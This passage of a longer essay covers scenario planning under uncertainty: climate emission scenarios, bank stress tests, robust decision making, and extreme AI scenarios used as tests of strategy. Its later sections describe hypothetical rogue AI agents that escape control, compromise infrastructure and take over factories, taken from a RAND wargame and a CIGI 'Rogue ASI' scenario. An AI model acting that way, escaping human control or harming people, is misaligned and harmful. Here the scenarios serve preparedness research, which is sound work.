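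The new High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries stop cooperating and renewable energy may stop getting cheaper, perhaps because materials become scarce. People burn more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, but less than the estimated total that higher prices or better technology might make recoverable. The modellers found that a divided world and a rich, fast-growing one could produce similar emissions. They chose the divided world because adapting to climate change would be harder there, which makes it more interesting for studies of climate impacts.

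The low end of the range also rose, so the end of RCP8.5 was only partly good news. The team could no longer find a plausible path in which warming always stays below 1.5°C. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) quotes van Vuuren as saying that the world is in "a much worse situation" than 15 years ago.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities because, much as the IPCC explained in 2001, estimating them requires choices on which researchers disagree. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those in the middle. This is a change from calling the scenarios "equally sound". Users now know something about which scenarios are more likely, but not whether "non-negligible" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

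To prevent the old confusion, the team states that the High scenario is clearly not business as usual and that no scenario in the set assumes a world without climate policy. It also warns against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely. Many users will probably do so anyway, because they need a baseline and Medium is the closest to one. That would be a much smaller error than using RCP8.5 as the baseline, but still an error, because governments may well strengthen or weaken their policies.

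Another limitation is that the modellers left the effects of climate change out of all seven scenarios, so that other researchers could add them without counting them twice. In the High scenario, the world therefore warms by more than 3°C without any damage to its economy. This omission is sensible in an input to further research, and the team says that its judgments of plausibility depend on it. But it makes the High scenario unrealistic as a description of a future world.

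### Keeping the purpose attached

The purpose of any scenario can be forgotten in the same way. The people who write an extreme scenario usually state its purpose in their paper. Then another researcher downloads the data, an engineer copies a curve from that researcher's article, and a newspaper reports the engineer's result. By then only the scenario's name and numbers are left, and they don't show that it was a test.

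The explanation therefore has to appear wherever the result does. A study that uses an extreme scenario can show the result for a mid-range scenario beside it and state what the extreme scenario leaves out. Climate researchers can often report effects by degree of warming instead of by scenario. A finding about heatwaves at 3°C of warming remains useful whichever emissions path produces that warming. This works less well for sea level, which also depends on how long the warming lasts.

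The harbour authority's engineers could report that the old barrier would fail if the sea rose by a metre. This is a statement about the barrier, and they can support it with an extreme scenario, whatever its probability. If they reported that the barrier will fail by 2100, they would be making a forecast and would need evidence that the sea is likely to rise that far by then.

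## Bank stress tests and robust decision making: searching for the future that breaks a plan

The harbour authority's engineers could find their barrier's weak point because they knew the danger was the sea. A bank or ministry often doesn't know which possible future would hurt it most, and people who pick a few scenarios by hand may miss it. Banks and policy analysts have therefore developed ways to search for it by computer. They start with what they want to test, such as a loan portfolio or a government policy, and look for futures in which it fails.

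### "Severe but plausible"

In a stress test, a bank calculates what a harsh scenario, such as a deep recession, would do to its finances. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, uses the usual description of such a scenario, "severe but plausible". The scenario has to be severe enough to expose a weakness and plausible enough for the bank's directors to act on the result. These requirements conflict because harsher scenarios are usually less plausible.

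Before the financial crisis of 2008, most banks tested themselves against scenarios that were far too mild. Even the scenarios they called severe typically produced losses of no more than three months' earnings. Their risk models relied on historical data, and the preceding years had been calm. Scenarios copied from earlier crises left out the risks of new products, such as complex securities backed by American mortgages. Banks also assumed in their models that the relationships between markets would stay as they had been. But in the crisis, trouble in one market forced banks to sell assets in others, which spread the losses.

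According to the Basel Committee, boards and senior managers often regarded extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible, much as NASA's leaders had dismissed commercial spaceflight. Yet some banks already had some of the relevant knowledge. Their staff who lent to households were cutting back on risky American mortgages while their traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same kind of loan. A test of the whole bank would have brought the two groups together.

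The committee told banks to use a range of severities and to give more weight to expert judgment about dangers that had not yet occurred. (It replaced these principles with more general ones in 2018, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes updated stress testing principles*.) But a board can still veto an expert's scenario by calling it implausible, unless the bank has some other way to judge plausibility.

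### Plausibility as a distance

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, proposed measuring it. In their approach, a scenario becomes less plausible the further it is from the expected state of the economy. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each risk factor usually varies and which factors tend to move together:

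d = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of expected values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the factors vary and how closely they are related. With a single factor, d is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. The bank chooses a maximum distance, and a computer finds the scenario within that distance that causes the greatest loss.

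Suppose a bank loses 3x + 4y million, where x is the fall in house prices and y is the rise in unemployment, both in standard deviations from what the bank expects. Their correlation is 0.5, so they tend to rise together. For these two factors, the formula becomes d² = (x² − xy + y²)/0.75.

A risk manager picks a housing crash of three standard deviations and leaves unemployment at its expected level. The bank loses 9 million. The distance is √(9/0.75), or 3.46, which is more than 3 because a housing crash that doesn't affect unemployment is unusual.

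A more plausible scenario sets unemployment at the level expected in such a crash, which is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The distance then falls to 3 and the loss rises to 15 million. Breuer and colleagues show that whenever a tester fixes some of the factors, the most plausible scenario gives each of the others its expected value under those conditions. Leaving the other factors unchanged makes the scenario less plausible and can also hide much of the loss.

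The worst loss within a distance k is k times the standard deviation of the loss, which is √(3² + 4² + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 4), or about 6.08 million. For a distance of 3, the worst loss is 18.2 million.

| Scenario | House prices (x) | Unemployment (y) | Distance | Loss, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing crash alone | 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 9 |
| Housing crash with the unemployment one would expect | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
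| Worst scenario within distance 3 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 3 | 18.2 |

The worst scenario causes twice the loss of the risk manager's hand-picked housing crash, although it is closer to the expected state and neither of its two factors is as extreme as that crash.

The probability of an outcome beyond a given distance depends on the number of factors. If the factors follow bell curves, about 1% of outcomes lie beyond a distance of 3 when there are two factors, but more than half do when there are ten. Earlier researchers had defined the plausible region by probability, for example as the region that contains 95% of outcomes. The worst loss then depended on how finely a bank divided up its risks. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two managers describe the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310, and the second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. A fixed distance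 avoids this problem, but somebody still has to choose that distance, and the formula doesn't help with the choice.

### Loans in Swiss francs

Breuer and colleagues tried the method on model portfolios of 100 one-year loans, worth €1 million in total. Some loans were in euros and others in Swiss francs. A borrower who earns euros but owes francs needs more euros to repay the loan if the franc rises.

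The hand-picked scenario, a recession in which the economy shrinks by 3%, had a distance of 5.42. For franc loans to the weaker borrowers, it reduced the bank's expected profit from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance turned that profit into a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulations required for the portfolio. Almost all the danger came from the exchange rate, so a bank that tested only for recession would have missed it.

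For euro loans to similar borrowers, the recession was a fairly good test, because it accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in profit in the worst case. The most useful scenario therefore depends on what a bank owns. Supervisors who give every bank the same scenario can compare the results, but may miss each bank's particular weakness. Searching each portfolio for its worst case also suggests how to reduce the risk. For example, a bank with franc loans could buy currency options that pay out if the franc rises sharply.

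The result depends heavily on the maximum distance, as the franc loans to stronger borrowers show.

| Maximum distance | Value of a euro in the worst scenario | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 francs | €14,855 |
| 4 | 1.77 francs | €13,859 |
| 6 | 1.19 francs | −€135,203 |

The expected rate was about 1.53 francs. Within a distance of 4, the worst case was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's interest margin. The search found a franc strong enough to make many borrowers default only beyond that distance. A supervisor who searched no further than 4 would have judged these loans safe.

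Later events suggest that 6 was not too far. The euro fell below 1.19 francs in the summer of 2011, less than two years after the paper came out, though the comparison is loose because the model covered a single year. The recession was even less remote. If economic growth followed a bell curve, it would fall 5.42 standard deviations below expectations less than once in 30 million years, but the euro area's economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper was published.

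The search was therefore good at finding a dangerous scenario, but the distances made real dangers look much too remote. The researchers say that their method overcomes the bias towards historical experience because it considers combinations that have never occurred, but the covariance matrix still comes from past data. A board that relied only on measured distance would therefore still be judging scenarios by the past, though more precisely than by its directors' sense of what is familiar. If typical shocks are twice as large as the data suggest, the worst loss within distance 3 in the example with house prices is 36.5 million instead of 18.2 million. The Basel Committee similarly objects to estimating the probability of a crisis, because the statistical relationships behind such estimates tend to break down under stress.

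### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Suppose the bank whose losses are 3x + 4y million would become insolvent if it lost 12 million. Since the worst loss within distance k is about 6.08k, a loss of 12 million first becomes possible at a distance of 12/6.08, or 1.97. At that point, house prices fall by 1.62 standard deviations more than expected and unemployment rises by 1.78 standard deviations more than expected. These conditions are only moderately bad, yet they would make the bank insolvent, while the risk manager's housing crash, at a distance of 3.46, would not.

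If both factors follow bell curves, the chance of losing more than 12 million is about 2.4%. Directors who distrust that figure still learn that a fairly ordinary recession could ruin the bank. They also see the damage a scenario would do before judging whether it is plausible, which makes the scenario harder to dismiss.

Before the crisis, most senior managers saw little value in such an exercise because they thought the failure was very unlikely. They judged its probability without looking for ways it could happen. The Basel Committee suggests that a bank with large holdings of complex credit products could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, and whether its hedges would still work if hardly anyone was trading and the firms on the other side of its contracts were in trouble.

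A reverse stress test can find a plan's breaking point without statistics or any forecast about AI. Suppose the labour ministry's manual fallback for benefit payments is 60 clerks who can each process 100 payments a day. In a month with 20 working days, they can pay 120,000 people. If the ministry now pays 100,000, the fallback will fail when a long loss of the foreign model coincides with a rise of more than 20% in the number of claimants. The officials can then look for what might cause such a rise, such as mass lay-offs, an ordinary recession, or a trade war that also cuts off the model.

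### Thousands of futures

Policymakers often face problems for which nobody has a covariance matrix. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method called robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts start with a plan, run it through hundreds to millions of computed futures, find where it does badly, improve it and test it again. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

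Analysts who use robust decision making usually measure how badly a plan does by its regret, which is the difference between its result and that of the best available plan in the same future. In a future where every plan turns out badly, a plan has high regret only if another would have worked better.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on environmental policy for the twenty-first century, using a simple model of a rich North and a poor South. One plan required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as the economy grew, whatever the cost. It looked robust at first. They then had a computer search from 500 random starting points for the future in which the plan had the highest regret. In the future it found, the environment could absorb a great deal of pollution, but cleaner production in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, so the plan ruined the South's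 economy for little benefit.

The researchers therefore added an escape clause, which relaxed the target whenever the annual cost rose above 1% of a region's output. This new plan, called Safety Valve, had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures they tested, or about 2%. In the worst case they found, the South's people were very sensitive to pollution. The escape clause let pollution grow, and waves of epidemics followed. A plan with looser targets but no escape clause did better across those 51 futures.

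The researchers considered probability only at this stage. They calculated that policymakers should keep Safety Valve unless they thought each of the 51 bad futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. At exactly ten times, the bad futures would have a combined probability of 510/(510 + 2,227), or about 19%. People who could never agree on a probability for each future might still agree that the bad futures had a lower combined probability than that. When the researchers added the possibility of a sudden technological advance, this threshold fell to about five times as likely, or a combined probability of about 12%.

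This procedure postpones judgments of likelihood but still requires them. The calculation treats all the futures within each group as equally likely. The researchers had also discarded more than half of their 5,000 sampled futures because the population in 2050 was outside the range they considered plausible. This is a reasonable use of plausibility, since population is easier to project than most of what was in the model, but a plan that failed only in the discarded futures would have passed.

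### What the failures have in common

It is impractical to discuss 51 failures one by one, let alone thousands, so analysts use scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes this as defining scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. An algorithm searches the results for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. Uncertain Futures' online guide, *scenario discovery*, refers readers to Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper *Thinking inside the box*, in which the "box" is a range of values for each of a few factors.

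Suppose the labour ministry tests its manual fallback in 1,000 computed futures, and it fails in 120 of them, meaning that some people wait more than a month for their benefits. The algorithm draws a box around the futures that combine an interruption of more than five weeks with the loss of more than 12% of office jobs. The box contains 100 futures, and the fallback fails in 90 of them. Its coverage is 75%, because it contains 90 of the 120 failures, and its density is 90%, because 90 of its 100 futures are failures. A larger box would usually contain more of the failures, but also more futures in which the fallback works.

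Here the analysis produces the axes, which the officials had to choose in advance for their intuitive-logics matrix. The computer also finds the thresholds that matter, such as five weeks, while the matrix contained only interruptions of one day and six months. The officials could now train more clerks and run the test again, or ask a forecasting panel for the probability of this one combination.

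The Centre for Future Generations relied on experts to judge which futures were relevant, whereas analysts using scenario discovery calculate relevance from a plan's failures. That makes the selection easier to check, but the analysts still choose the plan, the goals and the factors. For example, if the ministry's only goal were to stay within its budget, leaving benefits unpaid might count as a success.

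Water agencies have been among the main users of the method. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California served about 800,000 people and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. It got 56% of its water from the ground and imported 32%, and a drier climate could reduce both. *Uncertain Futures* describes how RAND researchers tested the agency's 2005 plan and nine adaptive strategies with a month-by-month model of supply and demand. For each strategy, they identified the conditions most closely associated with failure. VerdeXchange's *RAND Releases Report* describes the agency's choice as whether to invest now or later. An adaptive strategy can do both, for example by expanding some supplies at once and others only if the groundwater falls below a set level.

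The number of futures analysts test varies a lot. RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* describes a test of the El Dorado Irrigation District's long-term plan in just over 50 futures, with different assumptions about climate, urban growth and new supplies. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* reports many thousands of runs for the much larger Metropolitan Water District of Southern California. Five factors with three possible values each have 243 combinations, so a test of 50 futures can miss a failure that occurs only when several things go wrong together. But a small agency may learn more from 50 futures than from thousands if its managers can understand only the smaller set.

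The method has since spread to other problems. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies it to global climate policy as well as water. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. In AI policy, the Centre for Future Generations did something similar by hand, looking for policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios.

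### The break-even probability

Once analysts have found the conditions that break a plan, they have to decide whether to pay for protection. Suppose the labour ministry learns that a long interruption would cause 200 million in harm, twice its earlier estimate, and that a fallback costing 2 million would prevent all of it. If p is the probability of the interruption, the fallback prevents an average of p × 200 million in harm. It is worth its cost if

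p × 200 > 2, or p > 2/200 = 1%.

The officials don't need to know p, only whether it is above or below 1%.

Comparing regrets gives the same result. If the ministry buys the fallback and no interruption occurs, it regrets the 2 million it spent. If it doesn't buy the fallback and an interruption occurs, it regrets 198 million, the harm minus the cost of preventing it. The two choices are equally good when (1 − p) × 2 = p × 198, which gives p = 1%. Lempert and colleagues compared Safety Valve with its best alternative in the same way, but used average regrets over thousands of futures.

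The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of cost and harm. If the fallback would prevent only half the harm, the break-even probability doubles to 2%. The threshold also holds only if the ministry cares solely about average costs. A ministry that considers a loss of 200 million more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 2 million should buy the fallback at a lower probability.

The break-even probability is least helpful when estimates of p fall on both sides of it. If the ministry's advisers gave figures from 0.3% to 5%, the officials could commission more forecasts, though these might not narrow the range, or they could change the precaution. Suppose they could spend 0.2 million to keep a list of retired clerks and an up-to-date copy of the payment rules, and that this would prevent half the harm, or 100 million. The break-even probability would be 0.2/100, or 0.2%, so even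 the most sceptical adviser should support it. The full fallback costs another 1.8 million and prevents the other 100 million in harm. That extra spending is worthwhile only if p is above 1.8%, so the advisers would still disagree about it.

Officials can repeat this calculation for any future that frightens them, and may run out of money before they run out of futures.

### Without past shocks or an agreed model

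Both methods need a model that connects events to losses. Banks know what loans they have made and have decades of data on interest rates and currencies. Water agencies have long records of rainfall and demand. For transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, there is no series of past shocks from which to calculate a standard deviation or a correlation. Experts could estimate these figures, but the resulting distance would still be their opinion of what is plausible, expressed with false precision.

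Robust decision making depends less on data, because analysts can try many assumptions instead of estimating one. They can also use several models, which Lempert and colleagues suggest as a way to represent different schools of thought. For AI, one model might assume that automation greatly accelerates economic growth, while another assumes that energy or regulation limits it. People could adopt a policy that worked in both models without first settling that dispute. If the policy failed in only one, they would at least know which disagreement mattered.

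But running a model more times will not reveal a future it cannot represent. The environmental model did not include education, so it could not show whether better schools would have helped. Likewise, if the labour ministry's analysts left interruptions to the foreign AI model out of their simulations, they would not find that danger however many futures they ran.

Analysts have to rely on people's imagination to fill such gaps. Lempert and colleagues asked RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The experts proposed a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing familiar to us. The researchers changed the model to represent each surprise and found that none seriously weakened the case for the plan, but conceded that the experts could have found one that did with more time or more extensive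 changes to the model. This part of the method is much like a scenario workshop, except that the participants can calculate how their stories would affect the plan.

The number of failures can also mislead. Safety Valve's failure in about 2% of the futures does not mean it has a 2% probability of failing, because the share depends on the ranges of values the analysts entered. If the ministry's analysts raised the highest loss of office jobs in their model from 25% to 60%, the fallback would fail in more of the futures, although nothing in the world would have changed.

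Officials can still model what they know well. The ministry's clerks can pay at most 120,000 people a month whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, so the reverse stress test holds in both cases. It is much less useful if AI changes the benefit system itself. In an economy where few people earn wages, tax revenue, the rules and the number of claimants could differ so much from today's that officials would learn little from a model of the current system about whether the ministry's plan would work.

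## Extreme AI worlds as tests of strategy

A labour ministry's analysts can't model an economy in which few people earn wages, but somebody can still describe one in words and ask which of the ministry's plans would still work in it. Most people would call such a world implausible, but writers of extreme scenarios, which lie far outside recent experience, think planners should consider them anyway.

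### A book for every one-percent future

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a world of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Making one would require cheap computers, very fine brain scans, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson expects all three within roughly a century. Ems would then displace humans from almost all jobs, and most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive people.

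Hanson admits this may never happen. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future is important enough for a hundred books, every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. He thinks ems meet this standard.

So even someone who advocates studying strange futures uses probability to choose between them. His threshold also limits their number, because at most 100 mutually exclusive futures can each have at least a 1% chance. But whether a future meets the threshold depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities. "Ems displace most human workers" might pass, while the same future with all the book's details would fail because of the conjunction rule. The threshold therefore makes sense only for broad classes of future.

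Some critics told Hanson to study ordinary AI instead, because it was more likely. He replied that perhaps 100 times as many people work on ordinary AI as on his scenario, but it is probably not 100 times as likely, according to *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a post on the futurist Anders Sandberg's blog. The first people to study a scenario also make the easiest discoveries, so Hanson would give less likely scenarios more attention than their share of the probability.

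Whether that follows depends on how quickly the discoveries run out. Suppose ordinary AI is ten times as likely as ems, and we want to maximize insight, weighted by the probability of the future it applies to.

| What extra researchers add | Best split between ordinary AI and ems |
|---|---|
| Four times as many people produce twice the insight | 100 to 1 |
| Each doubling adds the same amount of insight | 10 to 1 |
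| Each doubling halves what is left to discover | about 3 to 1 |

Hanson's conclusion holds only in the last case. A subject that one book can largely cover may well be such a case, so his argument supports having a few people work on ems, but not hundreds.

Ems (brain emulations) now look less likely to displace workers before ordinary AI does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and ordinary AI has since advanced very quickly. Parts of his book *The Age of Em* could still be useful, because employers can copy a capable software agent as easily as an em, with similar effects on wages. Hanson also saw no good case for spending resources on AI's dangers so early. Studying an extreme scenario takes few resources, and a government can't use a 1% threshold for writing a book to decide when to act.

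### The hardest cases first

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota do want governments to act. Their report follows a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran with the government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

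The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers to get 30 futures. They kept five, favouring extreme ones because they considered them more challenging and more neglected.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Very capable, but still short of humans in a few key abilities | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
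| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the lack of progress in the AI Stall scenario highly unrealistic, and they think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence. They still included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers are aiming for controllable superintelligence, so somebody should examine what would happen if they succeeded.

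Their main argument is that the stakes are high enough that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for AI that matches or far exceeds people, even if it had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. It is also not very low, since it is five times the break-even probability for the ministry's manual fallback.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

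RAND has turned extreme scenarios into exercises. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness" and reports 52 sessions in one year, based on nine crises. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of sessions in total.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's top security advisers for two hours, without preparation. They had to assume that the world 12 to 18 months ahead would be much like the present, apart from the crisis.

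In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The players had few existing plans. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down machines that belonged to private companies. Some pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications. Players in two sessions disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because the civilians might destroy equipment that the country would need for its recovery.

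The players' preferred responses also conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. If China had launched the attack, the players wanted to mobilise forces to pre-empt a Chinese move around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks.

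Smith and colleagues report no change in government policy afterwards. They planned further sessions in which players might have some of the missing tools, such as a quick way to identify an attacker. That is sensible, because players' requests for the tools don't show that the tools would help. The exercise is evidence of how prepared officials are, but not of whether AI agents could spread so widely, because the designers had decided in advance that they would.

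*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme scenario, run with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Criminals used a fictional state-backed model for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so pressuring the first developer no longer helped. The officials had not agreed in advance when such attacks would become a national crisis, and spent time debating that instead of responding. They also had to trust the developer's account of the risks.

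Such exercises are spreading. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister announced plans for G7 exercises in October, without giving a date. There is much less evidence that they change what governments do.

### Assumptions that mild scenarios share

Mild scenarios can leave an assumption untested because it holds in all of them. In Robot Insurgency, the ordinary-looking cyberattack in the first half revealed that nobody had a shutdown plan. But only the rogue agents made players ask how to work out an AI's goals, or what rules should govern a fight with an opponent that exists mostly in computer networks.

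An extreme scenario at the Ottawa workshop revealed how much participants relied on American goodwill, which a milder one might never have done. Participants discussed a single controllable superintelligence twice, once in American hands and once in Chinese hands. They debated both the benefits and the dangers of the American version but identified no benefits in the Chinese one. Some thought American control less dangerous because the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if that changed, some could suggest only that Canada should hope to be on America's good side.

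The labour ministry's manual fallback has a similar weakness. The clerks have a copy of the payment rules, but if rogue agents had spread through every network, they would also need a list of claimants and a way to pay them that didn't depend on those networks.

However, a week-long power cut would reveal the same problem, and nobody would call it implausible. Officials may need an extreme scenario to find a weakness, but a milder one will probably work better when they ask the finance minister for money to fix it.

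### Dator's rule

The futurist Jim Dator proposed that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. Recent experience with AI gives this some support. Within six months of the publication of British scenarios for 2030, AI passed a limit in mathematics that the slowest scenarios had assumed. Most groups of forecasters also underestimated its progress in mathematics. People's sense of what is ridiculous has often been too strict. But it is easy to remember the strange predictions that came true and forget those that haven't, such as brain emulations ("ems"), which nobody has built.

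The rule fails as a way to choose scenarios because it requires useful ideas to seem ridiculous but doesn't imply that ridiculous ideas are useful. If a workshop lists 1,000 ridiculous ideas and ten are useful, all 1,000 pass, so the rule doesn't help anyone find the ten.

Dator's rule would also reject some good scenarios. The loss of the foreign model that runs the ministry's benefit payments is among the most useful futures the officials could consider, and it isn't ridiculous. What seems ridiculous also depends on the listener. Many Shell managers found a comfortable energy future quite reasonable until the planners showed that it needed three miracles. At most, the rule can stop a group from dismissing an idea just because people laughed at it.

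### More extremes than anyone can study

Critics can object that there is no limit to the number of extreme scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that identified 14 uncertain factors, which could combine in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios.

Selecting scenarios by their stakes alone doesn't shorten the list. *My adventures in demonology*, another post on Sandberg's blog, looks for a probability below which we could ignore a risk of destroying the world. A chance of one in ten billion means less than one expected death among people now alive. But if extinction would also prevent 10⁴⁶ future lives, the cut-off might have to be one in 10⁴⁶, and we would have to investigate every risk above it.

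Nick Szabo, in *Beware Pascal's Scams*, adds that a low probability in arguments like these usually reflects poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. Szabo, whose targets include Hanson, also denies that sceptics have to disprove every half-plausible catastrophe. He is right about the burden of proof. Poor evidence is a reason to do a small investigation before taking a large precaution.

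Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he warns that anyone who panics at every 0.01% chance of something big will have no attention left for likely dangers. He contrasts such cases with the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi considered one a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and his own team produced one in 1942.

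Planners will have fewer extremes to consider if they group them by the plan each would break. Ems, superintelligence and the British Take-Off scenario would all leave the ministry's retraining scheme with few jobs to train people for, so officials don't need to study each one separately. They should also add up the probabilities within a group, as with the ten ways the benefit payments could fail. If thirty mutually exclusive extremes would stop the payments, and each has a 0.05% chance, their combined chance is 1.5%, which is enough to justify the fallback.

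Another objection is that extreme scenarios take up planners' attention and damage their credibility. They need little attention. Girven's 52 sessions took just over 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 27 hours per session, less than one person's working week. The risk to credibility is more serious, because people may take a rehearsal as a sign that its organisers expect the event. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) presents war games at leading AI companies as evidence that they are preparing for a revolt against their products. Climate researchers had a similar problem when people mistook RCP8.5 for a forecast. Organisers can reduce this risk by stating which plan they are testing.

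### Planning for convenient worlds

Planners are sometimes drawn to unlikely worlds because their plans would work there. An AI company might reason that all its plans will fail if nobody can control a superintelligence, so it may as well assume that somebody can. Yudkowsky has warned that planning only for such worlds is wishful thinking. Convergence Analysis similarly notes that some "theories of victory", its term for accounts of how humanity avoids catastrophe, are possible only if making AI safe turns out to be technically easy.

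The company's reasoning is partly right, because effort is wasted in a world where nothing can help. But each convenient assumption a plan depends on makes it less likely to work. Suppose a plan is certain to succeed if AI is easy to control, rival companies cooperate and governments act in time, but fails otherwise. If each condition has a 30% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the plan has only a 2.7% chance of success (0.3³). A plan with a 5% chance of success in every world would be almost twice as likely to succeed.

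Planners should also ask whether any plan, not only their favourite, could help in the inconvenient world. The labour ministry's officials might assume that new jobs will appear, because retraining is pointless without them. But if none appear, the officials could still pay people an income.

### The mirror image

The most serious objection to relying on usefulness is that a precaution may help in one extreme world and do equal harm in the opposite one. Suppose the ministry could install a switch, costing 2 million, that automatically disconnects its benefit system from outside networks at any sign of rogue AI. If rogue agents attack the system, the switch prevents 200 million in harm. But criminals might learn to fake the signs, and then the switch would stop the payments and cause just as much harm.

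If p is the probability of the attack and q the probability of the fake, the switch is worth its cost if

200p − 200q > 2, or p − q > 1%.

The attack must therefore be more likely than the fake by more than one percentage point.

| Chance of the attack | Chance of the fake | Average net gain, million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | +8 |
| 5% | 4.5% | −1 |
| 5% | 5% | −2 |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | +0.8 |

At 5%, the figure Cass-Beggs and da Mota use, the switch may or may not be worth buying. It is a better purchase when the attack has a 1.5% chance and the fake is very unlikely than when each has about a 5% chance. Neither the size of the stakes nor the probability of the frightening world is therefore enough to decide whether to buy it.

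Mirror images are common in AI policy. The players in Robot Insurgency faced one when they had to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. In another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, China announced a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within a year, and an American company claimed to have it already. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with such AI to gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. Bypassing them might be wise if those players are right, but it could lead to a dangerous mistake if the company's claim is false.

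The CIGI report also recommends policies that could work against each other. It divides policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. It recommends that governments implement both as soon as possible and describes the costs as relatively modest. But one bet for AI Stall is to speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for Precarious Precipice is to agree international limits on overall adoption, if needed. The report's antitrust measures against a single all-powerful developer could also keep more developers competing, and in its Rogue ASI scenario, reckless competitors overtake the cautious companies.

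Opposite extremes cancel out only if they are equally likely and equally harmful, and even then the switch wastes 2 million. Officials need to know only the difference between the two probabilities, but even a difference of one percentage point can be too small to judge. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert and the median superforecaster were more than two points apart on a single extreme, extinction by AI. Planners who judge scenarios by their usefulness therefore still have to judge probability.

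Sometimes officials can wait until they know which world they are in. If the attack and the fake each have a 5% chance, an automatic switch loses 2 million on average. A switch operated by a person who can always tell the two apart gains 8 million, and if that person is right only 80% of the time, it still gains 4 million. This helps to explain why the players in Robot Insurgency focused so heavily on identifying the attacker.

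### Which extremes to keep

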